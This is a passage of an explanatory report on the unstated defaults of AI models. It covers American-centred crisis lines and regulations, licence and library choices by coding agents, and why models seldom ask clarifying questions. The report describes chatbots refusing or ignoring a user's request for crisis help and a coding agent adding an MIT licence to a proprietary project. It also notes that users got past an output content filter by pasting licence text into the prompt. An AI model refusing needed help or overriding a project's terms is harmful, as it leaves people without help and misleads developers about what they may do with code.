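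The models leaned most towards Canada on confidence in government, immigration and national pride. However, all of them were closer to Americans on the importance of religion and on whether most people can be trusted. Their answers also differed when they were asked to respond as a Canadian or as an American. On a question about government corruption, ChatGPT gave an average of 3.6 out of 10 as a Canadian and 6.9 as an American, a gap similar to the one between real respondents.

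A model whose answers are closer to Canada's than to the United States' does not necessarily match Canada best. If Americans average 7 on some question, Canadians 5 and a model 2, the model is closer to Canada but may be closer still to Denmark. The ten questions were also chosen for their large differences, so the results are little evidence about the many questions on which Canadians and Americans agree. Claude refused to give opinions without an assigned identity, so its default answers to these questions are unknown. Ali Asaria, who co-wrote the study, accepts that the models may simply reflect wealthier and more educated Western populations, whose views happen to resemble those of the average Canadian.

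Even so, the result counts against a simple version of the claim that American text produces American values. The Americans who write most of the text online may not share the opinions of the average American in a survey, and a lot of American writing criticises American life. Post-training can also move a model's opinions away from those in its training text. Asaria's own explanation is that post-training makes assistants polite, tolerant and trusting of institutions, and therefore similar to Canadians. The study didn't test this explanation, but one could test it by asking base models and their post-trained versions the ten questions.

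The claim holds up better for practical conventions. A model can learn from American pages that people tip in restaurants without adopting their writers' opinions. The Canadian result also doesn't contradict the American default in Arif and colleagues' study, because Canada was one of the countries whose customs the models followed most readily. Canadian manners are much closer to American manners than Indonesian manners are.

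### Crisis lines for the wrong country

A wrong default can do more damage when someone needs help immediately. In December 2025 the technology news site The Verge published *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, in which Hart, a reporter in London, tested a range of chatbots. Hart, who was not in distress, told them about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number.

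| Chatbot | First response to a user in London |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini | Correct local crisis lines |
| Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI | US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Meta AI | A refusal, then services in Florida and the US national line after Hart reworded the message |
| Grok | A refusal that pointed to the International Association for Suicide Prevention |
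| Replika | A reply that ignored the message, then British services after Hart repeated the request |
| Earkick and Therachat | US numbers only |
| Ash | The US national line |

When Hart used software that made the connection appear to come from another country, ChatGPT and Gemini gave numbers for that country, so they were evidently using location data. The chatbots from Meta and Anthropic could also identify Hart's location when asked, so a lack of location data doesn't explain why they gave American numbers.

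Frequency in training text does not explain all of these answers. Earkick's co-founder said its web version would have given American contacts whenever it had no location, which sounds like a decision by the developer. When Hart tested Ash a second time, the reply still contained the American number, but a pop-up beside it offered the correct British services. The wrong number can come from the model or from the software around it, and a user can't tell which.

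Hart's test included only a few conversations per chatbot, and some of the products have since changed. Meta said it had fixed a technical fault, and its chatbot pointed to local services when Hart tried again.

A larger test gave a similar result. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes how Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for a different country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). The researchers want a minimum safety standard for such products that includes correct local emergency numbers, Science in Poland reports.

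*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) is a bigger study, covering 30,660 responses from five models to messages about mental health. The researchers ran it outside the United States and report that the models commonly gave generic or American contact details, but they don't say how often. The models' average scores for appropriateness were still between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5, which seems hard to reconcile with so many useless contact details.

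The scoring method explains how both can be true. In the study's preprint, *Between Help and Harm* (2025), the top score for a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts requires resources suited to the person's location, a check for immediate risk and a follow-up question, among other requirements. A reply without local resources could still get 4, and there was no separate score for location. The AI model that graded the replies also received no information about where the user was, so it could check whether a reply contained a crisis line but not whether the line was in the right country.

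The models in this study received only the user's message, so they had no location to use. GPT-5 nano often dealt with this by listing helplines by region. One reply from Llama 4 Scout told the user to contact a local emergency number or the "national" poison hotline, then gave the American hotline number without mentioning the United States.

Leading chatbots are getting better at detecting overt signs of suicidal intent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Better detection doesn't ensure that they give users a crisis line in the right country. A chatbot that recognises more crises will also give out more crisis lines, so more people could get a number for the wrong country unless developers fix that too.

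### American agencies and unlabelled units

Questions about workplaces and products are usually less urgent, but they also leave the country unstated. Someone who asks how high a guard rail should be, or whether a food additive is safe, may get an American agency's rules without realising it.

WildSEEK, the collection of real English questions that Ceron and colleagues assembled, comes with detailed criteria for this kind of default. An AI judge first checks whether the question indicates a country, for example through a currency or a reference to Britain's National Health Service. If it finds no such sign, it looks for American rules in the answer. These include:

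- an American regulator as the main authority, such as OSHA for workplace safety or the FDA for food and medicines
- a dollar amount as a universal norm, such as the $250,000 limit on insured bank deposits
- American employment law, licences or professional standards, such as the fire codes of the NFPA

An answer fails if it presents American rules as if they applied everywhere, but passes if it clearly identifies them as American or tells the user to check the local rules. For example, an answer that names OSHA passes if it adds that OSHA covers the United States. The failure rate therefore measures only unstated assumptions.

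The overall failure rate of about 9% conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Factual questions, no search | Factual questions, with search | Analytical questions, no search | Analytical questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Web search roughly doubled Claude's rate and more than tripled GPT-5.4's on analytical questions, which are requests for advice or a comparison rather than a fact. The researchers tested only for a statistically significant decrease in the rate.

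These percentages are less precise than they look, because people found this criterion the hardest to apply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators' agreement was only 0.28 at first. It rose to 0.40 after they discussed their differences, compared with 0.79 across all the criteria together. In one of the study's examples, a user asked for the easiest way to make the most money, and the answer suggested American services such as Craigslist and DoorDash. It is debatable whether that is an American default or just a list of examples. A reference to OSHA in an answer about scaffolding would be a much clearer case, but the study reports rates by model and type of question, so it doesn't show how often answers about workplace or product safety failed.

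None of these tests scored units separately. A model can avoid many unit problems by naming the unit. "Cook the chicken to 165 degrees" is an American instruction that would badly overcook the chicken if read as Celsius, but "165°F" is clear to anyone who can look up the conversion. Naming the unit isn't enough for gallons, because an American gallon is about 3.8 litres and a British one about 4.5. A British gardener who follows an American weedkiller recipe measured per gallon will make it about 17% too weak, and an American who follows a British recipe will make it 20% too strong.

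### When the strictest standard is a sensible fallback

Most mistakes of etiquette are recoverable, but safety mistakes are more often permanent, and people have fewer chances to correct them. A guest who leaves food on the plate in Leeds can see the host's expression and explain, while a worker who follows another country's noise limit may notice the damage only after years of exposure. There are exceptions, since an insult can end a business deal and many differences between safety standards are trivial.

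A user who is given a foreign crisis line may not ask again. Ashleigh Golden, a clinical officer at a health technology company, told Hart that people in acute distress may give up after an unhelpful reply, or take it as confirmation that their situation is hopeless. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association warned that the wrong resources could leave someone more dejected than before. These are expert judgements about a plausible harm, and none of these studies tracked what users did after getting a foreign number.

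For some safety questions, a model can avoid guessing the country by recommending the strictest standard. Suppose three countries limit a worker's average noise exposure to 85, 87 and 90 decibels. A workshop that stays below 85 complies with all three limits. The owner may have to buy a quieter machine or better ear protection, but following the stricter limit doesn't put anyone at greater risk.

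Following the strictest rule works when the rules limit the same thing in the same direction and extra caution has little downside. Some etiquette also meets these conditions. According to the customs in Rao and colleagues' test, people in India should generally pass objects with the right hand or both hands. Few people elsewhere would object to either. Customs about whether to finish the food on a plate don't meet the conditions, because a guest can't both finish the food and leave some.

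The model must also identify the strictest standard correctly. If it has learned the limits of large countries well and those of small ones badly, it may miss a stricter limit set by a small country. Its answer should therefore include the source of the figure. An employer who wants to know what the law requires still needs the local limit, and shouldn't mistake a cautious recommendation for a legal duty.

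Caution about one risk can also increase another. The lowest maximum dose that any country sets for a medicine may be too low to treat the patient. Many safety conventions also have no strictest version. In American house wiring, a black wire is normally live, but in older British wiring it was neutral. No compromise is safe, so a model that explains how to replace a light switch has to find out which system the house uses. In either case, it should tell the user to switch off the power and test the wires.

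Emergency numbers also vary by country, and neither 999 nor 911 is more cautious than the other. The experts who spoke to Hart thought that a chatbot that doesn't know the user's location should ask for it before giving a number. Grok referred to an international organisation, which avoided choosing the wrong country but left a person in distress to search for help. Golden instead recommends giving a few direct links to local services, with a choice of phone, text or chat.

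## Software licences and other technical choices

A software project usually contains written evidence of its conventions, whereas a message to a crisis chatbot seldom includes the writer's location. A coding agent, which uses a language model to read and edit files and run commands, can check the project for its conventions before acting. If a developer says only "add a licence", the agent may be able to work out which one from the project's files.

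A software licence sets out what others may do with code, such as copy, change or sell it, and on what conditions. Putting code online doesn't grant those permissions, and GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reminds its users of this (*Legal Matters in Research Software*, 2025).

The MIT licence is permissive. Anyone may use MIT code in any product, including a closed one they sell, if they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a copyleft licence. It also allows use, changes and sale, but anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code must make the source code available and put the whole program under the GPL. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) draws the same contrast. A programmer might choose MIT to allow the widest possible use, or the GPL to keep later versions open.

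### An MIT licence on a project with GPL code

Suppose a developer writes a photo-sorting tool, copies in someone else's GPL-licensed module for reading image files, and tells an agent to "add a licence". The agent creates a file containing the MIT licence.

Anyone who reads that file will conclude that they may build the whole tool into a closed product. But the developer owns only part of the code and can't give that permission for the module. A company that relies on the file and sells a closed product breaches the module's licence, and so does the developer by publishing the combined program under the MIT licence. A GPL project, by contrast, may include MIT code if it keeps the notices. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) applies the same rule to chains of AI models built from one another, where a permissive licence can come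 before a strong copyleft one but not after it.

Several files could have prevented the mistake:

- the module's own licence file, usually called LICENSE or COPYING
- the comments at the top of its source files, which often name the licence in a short standard form
- the project's manifest, which lists the outside packages it uses and may declare a licence for the project itself
- the README or contributor guide, where the developer may already have named a licence

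The first two rule out MIT for the combined program and show whether the module allows only one version of the GPL or later versions too. The agent can't learn from them whether the developer would rather replace the module and keep MIT.

The mistake becomes harder to fix as a project grows, because changing a licence can require the consent of everyone who contributed code, according to *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (2025). Even a complete rewrite may not settle whether the licence can be changed. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a library that detects how a text file is encoded, released a version under the MIT licence that the release notes called a ground-up rewrite. Earlier versions used the LGPL, which is less restrictive than the GPL. Willison, a programmer who covered the dispute, quotes Mark Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. The photo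 tool is a simpler case because it contains the module itself.

### Which licence models choose

The MIT licence is the most common licence in public code. *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, in which MIT accounts for 39.3%, the GPL for 13.4%, the three-clause BSD licence for 7.3% and Apache 2.0 for 5.5%. A model that reproduced these shares would pick MIT about three times as often as the GPL. If post-training cubed the shares, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, the ratio would rise to about 25 to 1.

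*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer count of licences, covering software that uses language models and the models and datasets it depends on. Of the 16,876 items, 26.5% used the MIT licence, 22.2% used Apache 2.0 and 35.4% had no licence. MIT's share of the licensed items was 41%.

Having no licence is therefore the most common choice in that collection, although it accounts for only about a third of the items. On GitHub in 2015, 80% of repositories (project folders) had no licence. An agent told to add a licence can't follow that pattern, and one given no instruction about licensing may still add MIT to a new project, perhaps because it has learned from READMEs that mention a licence.

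No controlled study appears to have tested which licence a language model or coding agent chooses when nobody names one. The closest evidence is danb.me's *LLMs are Directing Open Source Licensing*, written by a moderator of an open-source forum. Many times a week, the moderator saw projects whose README named the MIT licence and linked to a licence file that often didn't exist. Several project authors confirmed that they had used a language model. This is good evidence that models sometimes add MIT by default, but it doesn't show how often, because nobody counted the AI-written projects that had another licence or none.

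A test could give agents several versions of the same small project, each with the instruction "add a licence":

| What the project contains | What a good response would do |
|---|---|
| Only the developer's own code | Choose any suitable licence, or ask |
| The same code and a manifest that declares the GPL | Add the GPL |
| The same code and a GPL module in a folder of third-party code | Add the GPL, or point out the conflict |
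| The same code and a notice that it is confidential company property | Avoid adding an open-source licence |

Each agent would run perhaps 100 times per version, each time on a fresh copy, with several wordings of the request. The first version would measure the default, and the other three would show whether evidence in the project overrides it. The researchers should also record which files the agent opened, because an agent that never reads the module's licence needs a different remedy from one that reads it and still adds an MIT licence. The last version matters because one user reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had tried to put an MIT licence on a proprietary project.

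Some services block long passages of existing text, which could distort the results because the MIT licence is under 200 words long and version 3 of the GPL has more than 5,000. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* attributes this error mainly to its efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing material. In 2025, mccoyb described the error on the forum Hacker News in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, and got round it by pasting the whole licence into the prompt. In *Tell HN* in 2026, freedomben reported the same error on three projects with the AGPL, a stricter relative of the GPL. An agent that meets this error might switch to a shorter licence. Supplying the full text of every licence in a local folder would remove the problem.

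Researchers could also count licences in projects that agents have already written. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) identifies such projects from traces that coding agents leave, and keeps those in which AI did at least 90% of the work by two measures. Comparing their licences with those of human-written projects of the same age and language would show whether the MIT licence is more common in the agent-written projects, but not whether the agent or the user chose it.

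### Copied code and conflicting licences

A model can also reproduce GPL code from its training data, which is a different risk from choosing the wrong licence. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to write Java methods (small units of code) that already existed in 146 copyleft projects. They flagged 239 of 6,917 methods (about 3%) as likely copies when the prompt contained only a method's first line and description, and 675 (about 10%) when it also contained the rest of the surrounding code. Accepting one copied passage may therefore make further copying more likely.

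These two problems can occur separately. An agent may write original code and still put the MIT licence on a project that includes a GPL module, or it may copy GPL code into a project whose licence the developer chose carefully. If both occur, no file in the project would show that part of the code is under the GPL.

Wang and colleagues studied a third question, how often licences conflict in existing software. They examined supply chains, each consisting of a piece of software and the models and data it depends on, and found at least one conflict in 52% of them. They looked for cases where a project's licence is more permissive than that of something it uses, as happens when an agent puts MIT on the photo tool. However, their count also includes missing licences and MIT projects that use Apache-licensed models, a combination that usually works if the developer keeps the Apache notices. Developers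 had confirmed 11 of the 60 conflicts the researchers reported to them. The study doesn't show how many of the licences an AI chose.

### Languages, libraries and frameworks

Researchers have measured other technical defaults much more directly. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that did not specify a language. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks.

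Python is a sensible choice for many short exercises, so the researchers also asked for the initial code for five projects that Python suits badly, such as a low-latency trading platform. Each model answered 100 times per project. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. The models could often name a better option than their default. When the researchers asked them which language would be best, the top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

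Small cues in a task affected which programming language the models chose. On one set of tasks whose reference solutions were in Java, Python's share fell to between 39% and 78%, and both Claude models used Java more often, although the prompts never mentioned Java.

The models' choices of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, followed a similar pattern. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across 525 Python tasks. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer one that was gaining users faster. The models also used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't need it. The main prompt told the models to use an external library, which probably encouraged this, though other wordings gave similar results.

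Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on GitHub fully explains these results. Python didn't have the most contributors there until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's history would contain a more balanced mix of languages. They suggest that model developers favour Python when selecting training data or during post-training. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these causes.

A popular default can also be the one that a model handles best. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The models succeeded much more often in mainstream languages than in niche ones such as Erlang and Racket, where much of the code failed to compile. A beginner who needs a working script may well be better off with Python than with a language that is better in theory but that the model writes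 badly. This argument is weaker when the software is a trading platform, because code that runs can still be too slow to use.

More recent agents don't always choose the most widely used tool. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code, such as "add user authentication", in four small projects. They used three Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026 and recorded the main tool in each response:

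| Choice | Most common tool | Share of identifiable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Managing an application's state | Zustand | 65% |
| Database | PostgreSQL | 58% |

Neither Redux, a long-established tool for managing state, nor Express, a very popular web framework, was ever the agent's main choice, although the agent mentioned Redux 23 times. The Agentic Engineer, a newsletter that discussed the results, points out that newer Claude models also tend to pick newer tools. Old code accumulates online, so a model that followed total counts would be slow to switch to newer tools. Recent training text, post-training or the quality of the tools could explain the shift. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their study can't separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training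 data.

The agent's choice often depended on the project. For hosting, it always chose Vercel in the two web projects written in JavaScript or TypeScript, but chose Railway 82% of the time in the Python project. In a minority of cases, it asked for more information instead of choosing.

### How existing code changes the choice

Most professional programming takes place in projects that already have conventions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, about a hundred times as many as any one model used in the earlier Python test. Much of this variety probably came from libraries that the projects already used, since the changes covered 1,832 projects in four languages and only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency. The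 higher count therefore doesn't mean that agents have broader preferences than models answering a bare prompt.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured agents' defaults separately from the influence of a project's files. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on six choices where both options work, such as whether a web service should return a task's ID as a number (1) or as text ("1"). With no relevant examples in the project, all four agents had the same default for each choice and followed it in 359 of 360 runs. When every relevant file used the opposite option, the agents followed the files, also in 359 of 360 runs.

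The researchers then varied which files used one of the two options. The agents were adding a feature for tasks, and the codebase had three files for tasks and three for projects.

| Existing files that used the option | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One task file | 21% |
| Two task files | 49% |
| All three task files | 96% |
| All three project files, but no task files | 4% |

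The effect of three examples depended heavily on where they were. In one setting, moving two examples between task files changed the result from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15, so the agents evidently didn't just follow the local majority.

The agents deferred to the existing code partly because the prompt in these runs told them to follow its conventions, without saying what those were. Claude Code has a similar standing instruction to copy a project's style and use its existing libraries, according to Amplifying's *How AI coding agents choose your stack*. Without such an instruction, an agent might use its own default more often.

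Stating a rule was the most reliable way to override both the default and the existing code. When every file used a different option from the intended one, agents used the intended option in 59 of 60 runs with a written rule, 38 of 60 with a code example, and none without guidance. A rule worked equally well in the standing instructions file that the agent reads at the start of a session, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In four real open-source projects, such a rule raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

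If licences work the same way, an agent would probably follow a GPL declaration in the project's main manifest but might ignore one in a folder of third-party code. Zhu and colleagues didn't test licences, and an agent may treat a legal notice differently from a coding style. The proposed licence test would settle this by comparing the second and third versions of the project.

### Unstated requirements and model updates

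Developers who build products on language models also leave requirements out of their prompts, and the model sometimes meets them anyway. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's requirements and left out the other 10. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

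In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a travel assistant mentioning visas only when the trip crosses a border. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have already learned format requirements in post-training because these are more universal. "Use the GPL if the project contains GPL code" is a conditional requirement, so these results give some reason to expect models to miss it.

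Only some of the requirements in the study are conventions. Choosing between a list and a paragraph is closer to a convention, since either would work, but a warning about bad weather is useful information. The percentages are probably out of date, since o3-mini, the study's reasoning model, already met more unstated requirements than Llama did.

Model updates can change the defaults that people rely on. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024, and three versions of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements became at least 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For instance, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. The prompt hadn't changed, so a developer would have had no reason to expect the difference.

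Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solves the problem. The models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but when the prompt stated 19, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Leaving out requirements that a model usually meets unprompted can therefore help it meet the others. A program that searched for the best set of requirements to state raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

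Developers were not very good at choosing which requirements to include in their prompts. The models already met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, so many of those instructions were probably redundant. It makes sense to leave out a requirement if a failure would be obvious and easy to fix, such as a missing summary, and to keep testing it after each update. A wrong licence can go unnoticed until other people have built on the code, so it makes sense to specify the licence in the instruction file even if the current model usually gets it right.

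## Why models notice ambiguity but rarely ask

A model can ask the user which convention applies when neither the prompt nor the project's files settle it. In ordinary question answering, models rarely ask, although many can tell that a question has several possible answers. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured models' ability to recognize ambiguity separately from their ability to ask about it.

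The test used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches. Human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. Some of the ambiguous questions don't specify a place. One, for example, is about when a television series starts, and the answer differs between the United States and Britain. Others leave out the year or use a name that several people share, so the test covers more than unstated conventions.

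Ten models answered each question as a user would send it. In a separate run, they judged whether the question was ambiguous. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked the user: ambiguous questions | Asked the user: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
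| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-4, recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none of the ten asked about more than 4.9% of them. Similarly, some models could describe a 70/30 split but not produce one.

The models recognize ambiguity less reliably than the first column suggests. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. Some of this apparent awareness is probably a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever someone raises the possibility. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but they still almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked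 most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

An AI judge sorted the replies into categories, none of which covered a stated assumption or a list of several answers. A reply that began "In the United States" would have counted as a direct answer. The study therefore shows that these models seldom ask, but not that they always hide the ambiguity.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them. Su and Cardie suggest that a passage makes a question look answerable.

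All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Most measurements on newer models come from coding agents, which often have a tool for asking the user questions. One exception is *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), in which a model had to work out what an expression in a conversation referred to and could ask first. Before any special training, the model asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, no better than the 79.2% it got by never asking. When a model is invited to ask questions, asking at the wrong times can be as much of a problem as asking too rarely.

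### How scoring one reply discourages questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models rarely ask clarifying questions because of how developers collect preferences. Raters usually judge only the model's next reply. A direct answer looks complete, but when the reply is a clarifying question, raters have nothing to check and can't see what the model would do with the user's response.

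Suppose again that 60% of users asking the tax question need the American date, 30% the British and 10% the Indian. A rater gives 1 point for the right date, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.3 for a clarifying question because it is reasonable but incomplete. Answering with the American date therefore earns 0.6 on average, twice as much as asking. A rater who saw the whole exchange would give the clarifying question 0.9, which is 1 point for leading to the right date minus 0.1 for the extra step.

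| What the rater sees | "It ends on 31 December" | "Which country do you pay tax in?" |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The whole exchange | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The gap is 0.3 whether raters see only the first reply or the whole exchange, but it favours answering without asking in the first case and asking in the second. In the formula for preference training, with $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^3$, or about 20. A model that asked 5% of the time before this training would ask about 0.3% of the time afterwards in the first case, and about 51% of the time in the second.

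Benchmarks can discourage questions even more, because asking may earn no credit. *RealSWE* (2026) points out that coding tests in the style of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems, give the agent one specification and allow no further interaction. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) add that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore have no reason to prefer one that asks.

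*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how scoring a single reply can fail to reward a question. A simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words but didn't say how to treat capital letters, punctuation or very common words. One reply supplied code that converted the text to lower case and removed common words, assuming the user wanted this. Another asked about the user's preferences. An AI judge that rated helpfulness from the reply alone preferred the code, although it was wrong for this user. A score based on correct code gave both replies zero, since the second contained no code. Only a score that included later turns of the conversation clearly favoured the question.

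This example shows that the mechanism can work as described, but it used an AI judge and a single conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi present their account as speculation, and Su and Cardie, who also attribute the behavior to training rewards, didn't test the idea. To confirm it for commercial assistants, researchers would need the developers' preference data, to see how often raters mark down a question that the user needed to answer.

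### Whether users would rather correct an answer

Raters may also be right that most users want the model to answer first. Reading "Assuming you file in the United States" and replying "No, India" takes about as much effort as answering a question, and Americans get their date immediately.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code use, provides some support for this. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. This fits a preference for letting the agent work and correcting it when necessary. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and users who let an agent run may still want it to ask questions.

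In a study by Wu and colleagues, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions, or a version trained to collaborate over several turns. One participant complained that the prompted version "asked me the same questions over and over". Judging by the reported time savings, conversations with it also took about 6% longer than those with the plain model.

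The trained version also asked questions, but it cut the time by 10.4% and raised satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the plain model. Participants evidently objected more to repeated or pointless questions than to questions in general. One participant still said the trained version had asked for information they had already given.

Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, also found that people liked the results of asking. Their coding assistant used one small model to detect unclear requests and another, trained on about 10,000 artificial examples, to write clarifying questions. In 78% to 82% of cases, depending on the criterion, participants preferred its final answers to those of an assistant that didn't ask. The criteria covered the quality of the answers but not the effort of replying to the questions.

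Users' preferences and the scoring method could both contribute. Raters may fairly mark down needless questions, and a reward model trained on their choices may then penalise necessary ones too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have one group rate first replies and another carry the same conversations to the end. If the second group still preferred answers to questions, users' preferences would explain the behaviour better than the scoring method does. Preferring answers also makes sense only if users can spot a wrong assumption, which is unlikely if the answer never mentions a country.

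### Training models to ask

If scoring only the first reply discourages questions, scoring what happens later should encourage them. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this as follows:

1. They took questions for which annotators had recorded one or more valid answers, and created a simulated user for each answer.
2. The model wrote six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question according to the answer that user wanted.
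4. The model answered again, using the reply.
5. A program scored every first response by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. In a tie, the direct answer won, to discourage needless questions.
6. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

If three users from America, Britain and India each ask when the tax year ends, answering "31 December" would satisfy only the American, while asking "Which country do you pay tax in?" could satisfy all three.

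This training raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 asked for clarification from 12% to 56%. For Llama 3 and Gemma, the share rose from about 40% after supervised tuning to around 60%. The answers also improved slightly. But Llama 2 remained poor at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

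Wu and colleagues extended the idea to several later turns. An AI model played the user, and the reward combined success at the task with a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. They trained the assistant model on coding problems, then tested it on questions, some of them ambiguous, about passages of text.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, started with supervised tuning on about 1,300 example dialogues. This made the answers better, but the model never asked a question in the test. They then added two rewards. The first measures how useful the user's reply was:

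$$\text{gain}=\ln P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{with the reply})-\ln P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{without it})$$

A fixed copy of the model supplies these probabilities. If the reply "India" raises the probability of 31 March from 10% to 70%, the gain is $\ln 7$, or about 1.9. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" might get only the reply "I'm asking about the tax year", and the gain would be near zero. In one of their examples, a table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. Asking for more context led to a wrong total, while asking "Which period are you asking about?" led to the right figure.

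The second reward concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for answering it without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets no bonus for answering one directly. Without this reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions. Much of the improvement therefore depended on people labelling the training questions as ambiguous or clear.

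| Model and training | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before Wu and colleagues' training | 16% | 10% |
| The same model, afterwards | 53% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after example dialogues only | 0% | 0% |
| The same model, after both rewards | 87% | 26% |

The two models took different tests, so the rows are comparable only within each model. Both models still asked many needless questions after training. In the collection that Li, Wu and Meng used, only 16% of the questions are ambiguous. At the rates in the last row, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous questions and 218 clear ones out of a thousand, so about 60% of its requests would be unnecessary. It asked much less often, at 6% and 9%, on two collections of general-knowledge questions from outside its training.

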